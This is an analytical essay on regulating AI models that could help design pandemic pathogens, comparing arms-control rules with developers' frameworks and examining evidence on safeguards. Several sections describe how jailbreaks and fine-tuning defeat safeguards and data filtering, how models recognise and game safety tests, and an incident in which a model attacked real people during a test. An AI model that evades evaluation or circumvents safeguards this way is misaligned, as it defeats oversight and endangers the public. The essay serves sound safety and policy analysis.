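Suppose a company trains a model for biology and drug research, and its testers find that the model would let a small trained team design a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Nobody has misused the model. The company keeps the weights on its own servers and wants to sell access. Such a model may exist soon. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

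Nobody wrote the rules for chemicals and pathogens with such a model in mind, so some of them apply to it only by analogy.

### The chemical weapons rules

Schedule 1 covers only chemicals, so it applies to neither the model nor a living pathogen, but a regulator could borrow the OPCW guidelines for adding chemicals to it. The ability to design pandemic pathogens has no history as a weapon, but it could still qualify because the guidelines also cover chemicals that pose a high risk for other reasons, such as their lethality.

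Peaceful use determines the schedule, so the result depends on whether the regulator classifies the ability or the whole model. The ability by itself has almost no peaceful use outside defensive research, so it belongs on Schedule 1. The whole model is useful to drug companies, much as phosgene is to plastics manufacturers, so it belongs on Schedule 3. The company has both in the same set of weights. Schedule 1 would let defensive researchers keep a small amount, but nobody can limit a model by quantity, since one copy can produce any number of designs.

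Under the general purpose criterion, the company may keep the model because its purpose is peaceful. A government that used the model to make a weapon would break the matching rule in the Biological Weapons Convention. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* explains that AI's involvement makes no legal difference under either treaty. Legality depends on the holder's intent, which can change without any change to the model.

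### The review of pathogen research

The US policy of July 2026 would deny federal funding for making the pathogen but not for designing it. It applies once a proposal includes plans to create a dangerous agent that came out of computational work. For the computational work itself, the White House will only convene a group to monitor developments, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

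One reason for waiting until the laboratory stage is that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it works, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes general-purpose models that already simplify technical procedures and troubleshoot laboratory errors, so AI may weaken the barrier on which the exemption depends. The exemption also fits badly with the policy's own definition of serious consequences, which can include an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as a workable design for a pandemic pathogen.

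The government has added another check between designing an organism and making it. Since 5 November 2026, its policy has required anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who verify customers and the sequences they order. According to the Congressional Research Service, this places duties on suppliers and customers but not necessarily on model developers. The Service also cites a warning from the US standards agency, NIST, that current screening tools might not detect new dangerous sequences designed by AI, such as those this model would produce. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) proposed the more direct remedy of extending oversight of dual-use research to computational work and to private companies.

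The 2017 funding test might have been stricter if officials had applied it to models, because of its rule about safer alternatives. Reviewers could have asked the company whether a model without this ability would serve drug researchers just as well, and rejected the project if so.

### The reasoning against mirror bacteria

The biologists' case against mirror bacteria applies less strongly here because a pandemic eventually ends and because many researchers would want the model, even though hardly anyone needs the pathogen.

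The outcome depends on who could remove the safeguards. Anyone who obtained the model's weights could remove its built-in controls, just as someone who obtained a mirror bacterium could remove the controls engineered into it. The biologists' reasoning therefore supports refusing to publish the weights or to train a model to design such pathogens, but it doesn't settle whether the company may sell access through its own servers.

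The biologists could also set their limit late in the process. They did not restrict mirror proteins and DNA because someone would still have to assemble them into a cell, and a regulator can forbid that separate step. An AI model may not need a separate step, because it learns many ordinary biological skills in the same training run, and the dangerous combination can appear without anyone trying to create it.

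### The developers' frameworks

The model would probably reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology, so the company would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI warns that a new threat of this kind could cause millions of deaths, with "few available societal safeguards".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold but a different response. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to making new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts. Anthropic would extend the protections it already uses against known weapons to more kinds of request and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats, but it would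 not halt. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that attackers would not become significantly more likely to succeed, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

Google could keep developing the model if its weights were secure enough, and Meta could continue once it had validated its safeguards. Any of the four companies could therefore end up selling access, perhaps to vetted customers first. Each company's own judgement of its safeguards determines the outcome.

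### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it regulates | Trigger | Do benefits count? | Can safeguards lift the bar? | Who decides | Compliance checks | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Listed chemicals | Danger and little peaceful use | Yes, when listing | No, beyond small permitted amounts | Treaty members | Declarations and inspections | First amendment after 22 years |
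| General purpose criterion | Any toxic chemical; a similar rule covers pathogens | Hostile purpose | Only if the purpose is peaceful | No | Treaty members | Inspections for chemicals, none for pathogens | Covers new agents at once |
| US pathogen policy, 2026 | Federally funded experiments | Dangerous outcome and serious consequences | Partly | No, researchers must change the experiment | Funding agency, with independent review | Signed statements and audits | Review at least every four years |
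| Case against mirror bacteria | Creation of the organism | Any attempt to make it | Yes, but judged too small | No | Scientists and funders | Mostly voluntary | When new evidence about the hazard convinces people |
| Developers' frameworks | A company's own models | Capability threshold | Sometimes | Yes | The company | Mainly its own tests and reports | Weeks or months |

The frameworks change fastest because the companies that must follow them also write them. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. By comparison, in December 2018 the OPCW evaluated one proposal to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect almost 18 months later.

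Revising rules quickly is useful when new models appear every few months, but it also lets a company change a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic (2026) explained that its May version revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new wording covers only whether a model replaces scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. Both could be right, since a threshold can describe one danger more accurately and still miss others. The model in this example could fall outside the revised threshold if it made the design work easier without replacing a specialist.

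Outsiders also depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. These conversations numbered 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The US pathogen policy also relies on self-reporting, but its independent reviewers may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. Chemical inspections are stronger still, although they cannot force a determined government to comply. *Verification methods for international AI agreements (2024)* gives the example of Syria, which used chemical weapons and failed to comply with OPCW inspections.

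### A model is harder to inspect than a chemical

An inspector can weigh a chemical and identify it from a sample. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training, but a poor result may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to use the model. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The tests also require scarce expertise. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* criticises the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for novel weapons. The evaluations that relied on human judgement may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Written exams are cheaper but less informative. *The LLM Mirage (2026)* points out that a model can answer detailed questions about a weapon's ingredients without being able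 to design a workable way to make it. It proposes a detailed list of dangerous capabilities, with tests of what models produce. The list would give regulators something like the chemical schedules, though each entry would describe a task rather than a substance. Testers would also have to repeat their work whenever someone improved a model.

Several researchers doubt that arms control can cope with a technology as broad as AI. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compare it to electricity. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) contrasts AI, which has countless civilian uses, with landmines and missiles, and calls a ban on all military uses of AI infeasible. These are good objections to banning AI in general, but weaker ones to banning a single dangerous ability. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* acknowledges that chemistry has the same problem to some extent, since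 the Chemical Weapons Convention has had to deal with misuse of household items.

*The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)* identifies two conditions that made earlier bans on chemical and biological weapons easier. The weapons were unreliable and hard to control, so armies gave up little by renouncing them, and countries could partly separate them from related civilian industries. The example meets the first condition, since a pandemic could also kill the attacker's own population, but it may not meet the second. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI (2024)* collected experts' views on restricting what models can do. Several experts thought this could work well against chemical and biological risks, but others doubted that developers could isolate the abilities they wanted to restrict.

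Another difference is that a government that wants more nerve agent has to make it, using equipment that inspectors may find, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them cheaply. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution (2025)* concludes that treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads this way.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* argues that comparisons with older weapons can supply useful concepts and warnings even where the old policies could not be copied directly. It also reports that researchers who find software too hard to inspect often suggest controlling the chips and data centres needed to train large models. These controls would catch the model in this example only if it were large. *The LLM Mirage* warns that dangerous capabilities may also emerge in small, specialised systems trained on carefully chosen data.

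### Regulating the purpose

Under a purpose-based rule, regulators would not have to separate one ability from another or amend the rule for each new model. The rule would cover models of any size. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) praises this breadth in the Biological Weapons Convention, though it argues that new technology is outpacing the treaty's definition.

It is hard to find out what someone intends before an attack. For chemicals, the condition that types and quantities match the stated purpose helps to expose a false claim. Quantity is less useful for checking pathogens, because they multiply and a small sample may be enough, and a design has no physical quantity to check. The nearest equivalent for a model is a record of who uses it and what they ask. A company could require customers to name their institution and project, then investigate requests that do not fit. This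 could work while the model ran only on the company's own servers, but not once the weights were public.

Existing treaties would not provide such a system. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* finds it unclear whether they could be used to assess a general-purpose model, and reports that governments have not agreed on whether advanced AI counts as a dual-use technology. A purpose-based rule therefore works better as a ban on misuse than as a test of whether a company may release a model.

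### Removing the knowledge

Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. If that worked, the model would lack the ability altogether. Developers would not have to judge their customers' intentions, and anyone who stole the model would get a less dangerous one.

Experiments would have to show whether filtered models stay safe when someone retrains them, but filtering faces two difficulties in this example even before any retraining. First, much of the knowledge that could help someone design a pathogen also helps scientists develop vaccines and treatments, a point that OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* makes about biological capabilities in general. Second, the pathogen is new, so there is no published recipe to remove. A capable model might work out a design from ordinary biology, or look up what it was missing. Filtering is therefore likely to work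 better against known weapons than against this new pathogen.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) considers restricting a capability justified, despite these problems, when the possible harm is great, other measures are insufficient, and the restriction can be targeted well enough that it does not mainly burden legitimate users. The pathogen model clearly meets the first condition and probably the second, since DNA screening might miss a new sequence. The third depends on whether the company can remove or block the ability while keeping the rest of the model useful. If it can, a ban on the ability would do little to hinder drug researchers. Otherwise, a regulator would have to forbid a valuable model or trust the company to control who uses it.

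## What evidence could show that no safeguard will be enough?

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether a company can block one dangerous ability and keep the rest of a useful model, and on whether any other safeguard would be enough. The strongest kind rules out a whole class of safeguards at once. The ease of copying published weights is an example. Records of experts breaking safeguards are weaker, because they cover only the safeguards that somebody tested. Signs that tests have stopped working are weaker still. Measurements of how much an unguarded model helps attackers are not direct evidence about safeguards. Finally, if nobody can complete a safety case, that shows a limit on what can be proved, and the safeguards may still be good.

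### Published weights cannot be recalled

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. People later downloaded that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot stop them from using or sharing their copies.

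People have already fine-tuned thousands of openly shared text models (trained them further on chosen examples) so that they stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them expensive. This conclusion also applies to safeguards not yet invented, as long as they are part of the files that users download.

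It does not show that publishing a particular model is dangerous. That depends on what the model can do once its safeguards are gone, which OpenAI tried to measure before it published gpt-oss.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how dangerous an attacker could make OpenAI's own model, gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had skilled engineers, good data and at least a million dollars of computing time, but could not build a similar model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to 0% without damaging its general abilities. Then they trained it to be as dangerous as possible in two areas. For biology, they gave it a web browser, specialist datasets and practice at finding errors in laboratory instructions. For hacking,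 they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

They compared the result with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, the lower of the two danger levels in its framework. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On separate tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the altered model performed about as well as o3. It scored below o3 on every hacking test, and no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

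OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the decision to publish rested on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could alter the model to reach High capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered versions had not reached that level. The second was whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

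This is the right kind of experiment because it estimates the risk that would remain if every safeguard failed. If the altered model had reached High, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to keep the weights private. The reassuring result is less conclusive because a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not restore the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also warn that a series of releases, each adding little, could together bring open models to High or Critical.

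The argument also depends on the model being fairly weak. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking without first training it to cause harm, so the reasoning that supported publishing gpt-oss would count against publishing Astra's weights.

### Can a model be made unable to learn the dangerous part?

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering the training data still protects a model after attackers alter it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on the full data and others on data without documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models lost no measurable ability in other subjects. These models did no better than chance on questions about the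 filtered topics when they could not compare the possible answers.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, whereas attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information, though, if someone pasted it into the prompt. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, largely prevented this. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the information, none of the defences worked, alone or combined.

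Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is also inexpensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker with suitable text could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. The paper's own experiments used protein language models, which predict the properties of proteins and which developers usually publish openly. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect those proteins, with little effect on predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

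Sometimes even fine-tuning is unnecessary. Evo 2 is a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that researchers could still use the model's internal activity to predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses.

However, developers can raise the barrier. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and repeatedly pushed the model away from the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone to reach the performance of an unfiltered model.

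That is a big improvement from a simple method, but the starting point is very low. If the same factor applied to the protein models, an attacker's computing bill would rise from about $80 to about $1,600. It would have to rise more than 12,000-fold to reach the million dollars that OpenAI assumed an attacker might spend. An attacker also needs the data and the skill to use it, and Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models cost more to restore. If undoing a safeguard cost about as much as training a similar model from scratch, the published weights would give an attacker no shortcut. A developer could answer the case against publication by showing this, but none of these studies comes close to doing so.

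### Safeguards that experts keep breaking

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can combine several safeguards. AISI has tested many such systems and found a universal jailbreak in every one. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request.

AISI compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on the newer one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours.

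That protection covers only a few subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow group of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. The speaker attributed the gains to the effort and money companies had invested, not to the models becoming more capable. This suggests that further spending would help, which weakens any claim that the biological risk is unmitigable. It also suggests that nobody has tried very hard in the other areas, so failures there are weak evidence of what is possible.

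The best-known public trials are Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what a model may and may not discuss. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for about a week. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels, one with a jailbreak Anthropic judged universal.

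These hours are not comparable with AISI's, because a crowd that includes beginners will spend far more time per success than a few specialists who attack models for a living. Both records show that skilled people could break the safeguards of the time. AISI has succeeded every time, which is a good reason to expect that skilled people will break the next safeguards too.

But a safeguard can be adequate without stopping everyone. Few people who want to start an epidemic could match the skill of AISI's staff, and a company can watch for the repeated attempts that jailbreaking involves. It can also repair a closed model when it learns of a jailbreak. However, once an expert has spent weeks finding a jailbreak, a beginner may be able to copy it in minutes, and the company may not hear of it in time.

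The trend in the effort needed to break a safeguard is therefore more informative than the failures themselves. If companies kept spending heavily on a safeguard and that effort levelled off well below what serious attackers would invest, that would be good evidence of a limit. For biological misuse, the published results so far suggest the opposite. The outside companies that attacked Astra's complete system also found no failure that was serious by OpenAI's criteria.

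### When models recognise a test

Developers often use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning. This monitoring works only if misbehaviour leaves signs the second model can detect.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might get worse. It divides oversight into checking a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, gives results from its tests since May. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

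One problem for testers is that models recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such recognition to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted while working through one scenario that the scenario was probably fictional.

Reviewers may learn almost nothing from a clean test result if a dangerous model can recognise the tests and behave well during them. Suppose they initially think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and their tests would expose a dangerous model 90% of the time and never wrongly flag a safe one. A clean result then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 9%. But if a dangerous model has an 80% chance of recognising the tests, and behaves well whenever it does, the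 tests would expose it only 18% of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result would then be about 45%.

Bad test results remain more informative than good ones when a model seems to believe that the test isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in which Anthropic's model acted against real people during an AISI test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. A model that reaches that belief through invalid reasoning during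 a test could do the same in deployment.

If a model can recognize tests, it is harder to show that safeguards work, but this does not show that they fail. The problem mainly affects dangers that come from the model's own conduct, because someone testing a filter against misuse can check directly whether they obtained the forbidden help. Developers could recover some of the lost information by disguising tests as ordinary work, examining the model's internal activity, or relying more on records of what it does in real use. If one of these methods looks likely to succeed soon, the natural response is to wait for it. The evidence becomes more serious if models learn to recognize each new test about as fast as researchers can design it.

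### What the laboratory trials found

Uplift trials measure the danger that safeguards have to contain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one held in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks. The tasks were modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and the rest to use the internet alone. Staff judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

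The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached each intermediate step, with few exceptions. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

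The trial's main result does not show that the models gave no help. So few people finished that, even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

The upper end of the range matters more for safety than the lack of a clear difference. In the earlier invented example, there are 20 attacks a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and the limit is 0.001 extra successes a year. If AI made each attack 2.62 times as likely to succeed, it would add about 0.032 successes a year, or 32 times the limit. Even the central estimate of 1.4 would add eight times the limit. A trial can therefore find no significant effect without ruling out an unacceptable one, although success at laboratory exercises is not the same as success in an attack.

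Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much more uplift when people worked on a computer. Their novices answered questions and solved design and programming problems in biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so people who learned to use them well could probably gain more. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards.

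This study had only 57 participants, and the researchers did not fully randomise it. Ten people alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, and a few found some of the test questions online. But the effect is too large to dismiss on those grounds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, takes the two studies as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

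That gap may already be smaller. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working in a lab. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations from the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including about which materials and methods to use. Models from 2026 gave much more accurate advice. At least part of the gap therefore came from the models' errors, which developers have been fixing.

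Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. One result from the trial supports this claim. More than half of the participants who had only the internet grew human cells through three rounds, which the organisers had expected to be harder.

A large measured uplift would show that the inherent risk is high and that safeguards must therefore meet a demanding standard, but it would not show that they cannot meet it. So far companies have responded to such evidence by adding protection. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own small trials were one reason it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A trial could measure residual risk more directly by comparing people who have only the internet with people who use a fully guarded model and are free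 to attack its safeguards.

### A safety case that nobody can finish

The difficulty of proving that safeguards work is easiest to see in the simplest kind of safety case, which relies on counting tests.

Suppose each attack independently has the same chance *p* of getting through. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* fail, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p* when this chance is less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on the safeguard's failure rate is about 3/*n*. The table applies this limit, assuming each trial takes an expert five hours, the rough figure from *State of Jailbreaks*.

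| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 500 hours |
| 0.56% | 540 | 2,700 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 15 million hours |

The second row corresponds to the 99.4% requirement in the earlier example. A company could do that much work, since 2,700 hours is well under two years' work for one person. The work in the last row would occupy more than 8,000 people for a year.

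If one attack succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and testers need more trials, around 850, to support the same claim. In practice the developer would fix the weakness. Strictly, the count should then start again, because the earlier trials tested the system before the fix.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem than the numbers. Suppose ten testers make 54 attempts each. One person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so these 540 attempts provide less information than one attempt each by 540 people. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If *r* is only 0.1, the 540 attempts are worth about 86, and the upper limit rises from 0.56% to about 3.5%. If no attempt succeeds, the testers can't estimate *r* from the results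 and have to guess it.

Real attackers violate the assumption in a worse way, because they learn from each failed attempt and share what works. A safeguard's failure rate can stay close to zero for months and then jump for all attackers on the day somebody publishes a jailbreak. Earlier trials by a fixed group of testers, however many, can't establish an upper limit on the failure rate after such a jump.

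Developers can reduce the burden of testing by combining safeguards. If an attack has to get through two independent layers, each layer can fail about 7.5% of the time, because 7.5% of 7.5% is 0.56%. About 40 trials without a failure would establish that rate for each layer. But the developer then has to show that the layers fail independently, an assumption that made Fouchier's estimate for the bird flu laboratory so doubtful. In *Deep Ignorance*, a combined attack defeated two defences that each covered the other's weakness.

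In another kind of safety case, developers avoid the counting problem by arguing that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss. Developers can't make it once a model is capable enough, so for the most advanced models they have to base their case on the safeguards.

An unfinished safety case shows only that nobody can confirm the safeguards work. Testers who ran 540 trials could not distinguish an excellent filter that fails once in 100,000 attacks from one that fails once in 200. A better kind of argument, such as one based on a design that makes the dangerous step physically impossible, would close this gap in the evidence. More money and time will not close it if the limit is the number of trials anyone could ever run.

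### From "none found" to "none exists"

Failing to find an adequate safeguard doesn't show that none exists, just as developers can't conclude that a system has no jailbreaks because testers failed to find one. In Anthropic's trials, the first group of testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. Someone in the second group found one within about a week, though that group was attacking a different version.

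The 3/*n* rule cannot measure this gap for safeguards because it applies to repeated trials of the same thing, and engineers design each new safeguard knowing why the last one failed. Ten failures therefore do not show that the eleventh attempt is unlikely to succeed. For example, Glarou and Jaggi improved on plain filtering about 15 months after O'Brien and colleagues published their results.

A general argument comes closest to showing that no safeguard will be enough, because it covers safeguards nobody has tried. The argument about published weights is of this kind, and so is the argument that anyone who obtained mirror bacteria could remove their built-in controls. Such arguments depend on their premises. The one about weights assumes that tampering with a model stays much cheaper than building one, so it would fail if the cost of tampering rose enough.

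When no general argument is available, the weight of a failed search for safeguards depends partly on who did the searching. A company that wants to sell a model has a strong incentive to find a safeguard that works, so its failure after a long and well-funded effort is more convincing than the same failure by its critics. Separate failures by several such companies would be even more convincing, provided they had tried different approaches. Axios reported in November 2026 that employees had doubts about their companies' strongest internal models. Those doubts are a weak form of this evidence, and would be much stronger if the companies published what they had tried and how it failed.

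The claim that no safeguard will be enough is also easier to support when it applies only to a release on a particular date, because nobody then has to show that no adequate safeguard will ever exist. Suppose a company plans to release a model in three months, the only promising safeguard has worked on models a hundredth of the size, and testing it properly would take a year. Those facts show that the safeguard will not be ready for that release. They would not show the same for a release two years later, when someone would have to reassess the evidence.

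## How certain must one be before stopping, and who must prove it?

Evidence about safeguards rarely settles whether a risk is unmitigable, so developers and regulators have to decide while still unsure. They can err by stopping a capability whose risks safeguards could have managed, which loses its benefits, or by going ahead with one whose risks no available safeguard could manage.

Scientists usually guard most carefully against false alarms, because a false finding can mislead later research. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, many philosophers think regulators should instead guard most carefully against missed dangers, since wrongly declaring a substance safe can be disastrous. How cautious to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

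### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the chance that the risk is unmitigable, *H* the harm of proceeding if it is, and *B* the benefit lost by stopping if it is not. Proceeding has an expected loss of *pH*, and stopping has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Stopping is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

| Harm compared with benefit | Stop if the chance exceeds |
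|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 9.1% |
| 100 times as large | About 1% |
| 10,000 times as large | About 0.01% |

If the harm is 100 times the benefit, someone who is 98% sure that safeguards will work should still stop.

The inputs are harder to get right than the arithmetic. *H* is the expected harm, not the size of the worst case, because an unmitigable risk may never lead to a disaster. Suppose proceeding with an unmitigable model would bring a 5% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and the model's benefits are worth $50 billion. Then *H* is $500 billion, and the break-even chance that the risk is unmitigable is 9.1%. Mistakenly using the full $10 trillion for *H* would lower that threshold to 0.5%.

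People also disagree about what to count in *H*. If it includes all the future generations that human extinction would prevent, it may be thousands of times larger than if it includes only people alive today. So two people could agree on every fact about a model and its safeguards and still reach opposite decisions.

The benefits are also disputed, because stopping can itself cause harm. A withheld biology model might have helped researchers develop a vaccine, and a withheld hacking model might have helped defenders repair their software. These losses belong in *B*. If a model would substantially reduce some other catastrophic risk, *B* could be nearly as large as *H*, and the break-even chance would be close to 50%.

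Nobody can estimate *p* from past records, which is common in decisions about new technology. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The paper argues that the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability that should prompt action.

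One objection is that anyone could then block anything by alleging a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this answers the objection only if people have good reasons for those probabilities. A regulator should therefore ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen before putting any number into the rule.

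### What a reversible pause is worth

The break-even rule compares only proceeding and stopping, but a developer can often wait and learn more. Suppose *H* is 100 times *B* and the chance that the risk is unmitigable is 0.5%. The rule favours proceeding, because the expected loss from proceeding is half of *B*, while stopping gives up nearly all of *B*.

Suppose that a year's pause would lose 5% of *B*, and that research during that year would detect an unmitigable risk 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the developer pauses and then follows the result, the expected loss is 5% of *B* from the delay plus 10% from the cases the research misses. The total of 15% is far below the expected loss from either original option. But if nobody does useful research during the pause, the total is 55%, and the developer would have done better to proceed at once.

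The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies the same reasoning to environmental harm in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, he recommends that they buy an "option" to prevent it later, as an investor pays to keep a choice open. The economist Alan Randall, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that a precaution should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. The more evidence it is likely to produce, the less evidence regulators should need before imposing it.

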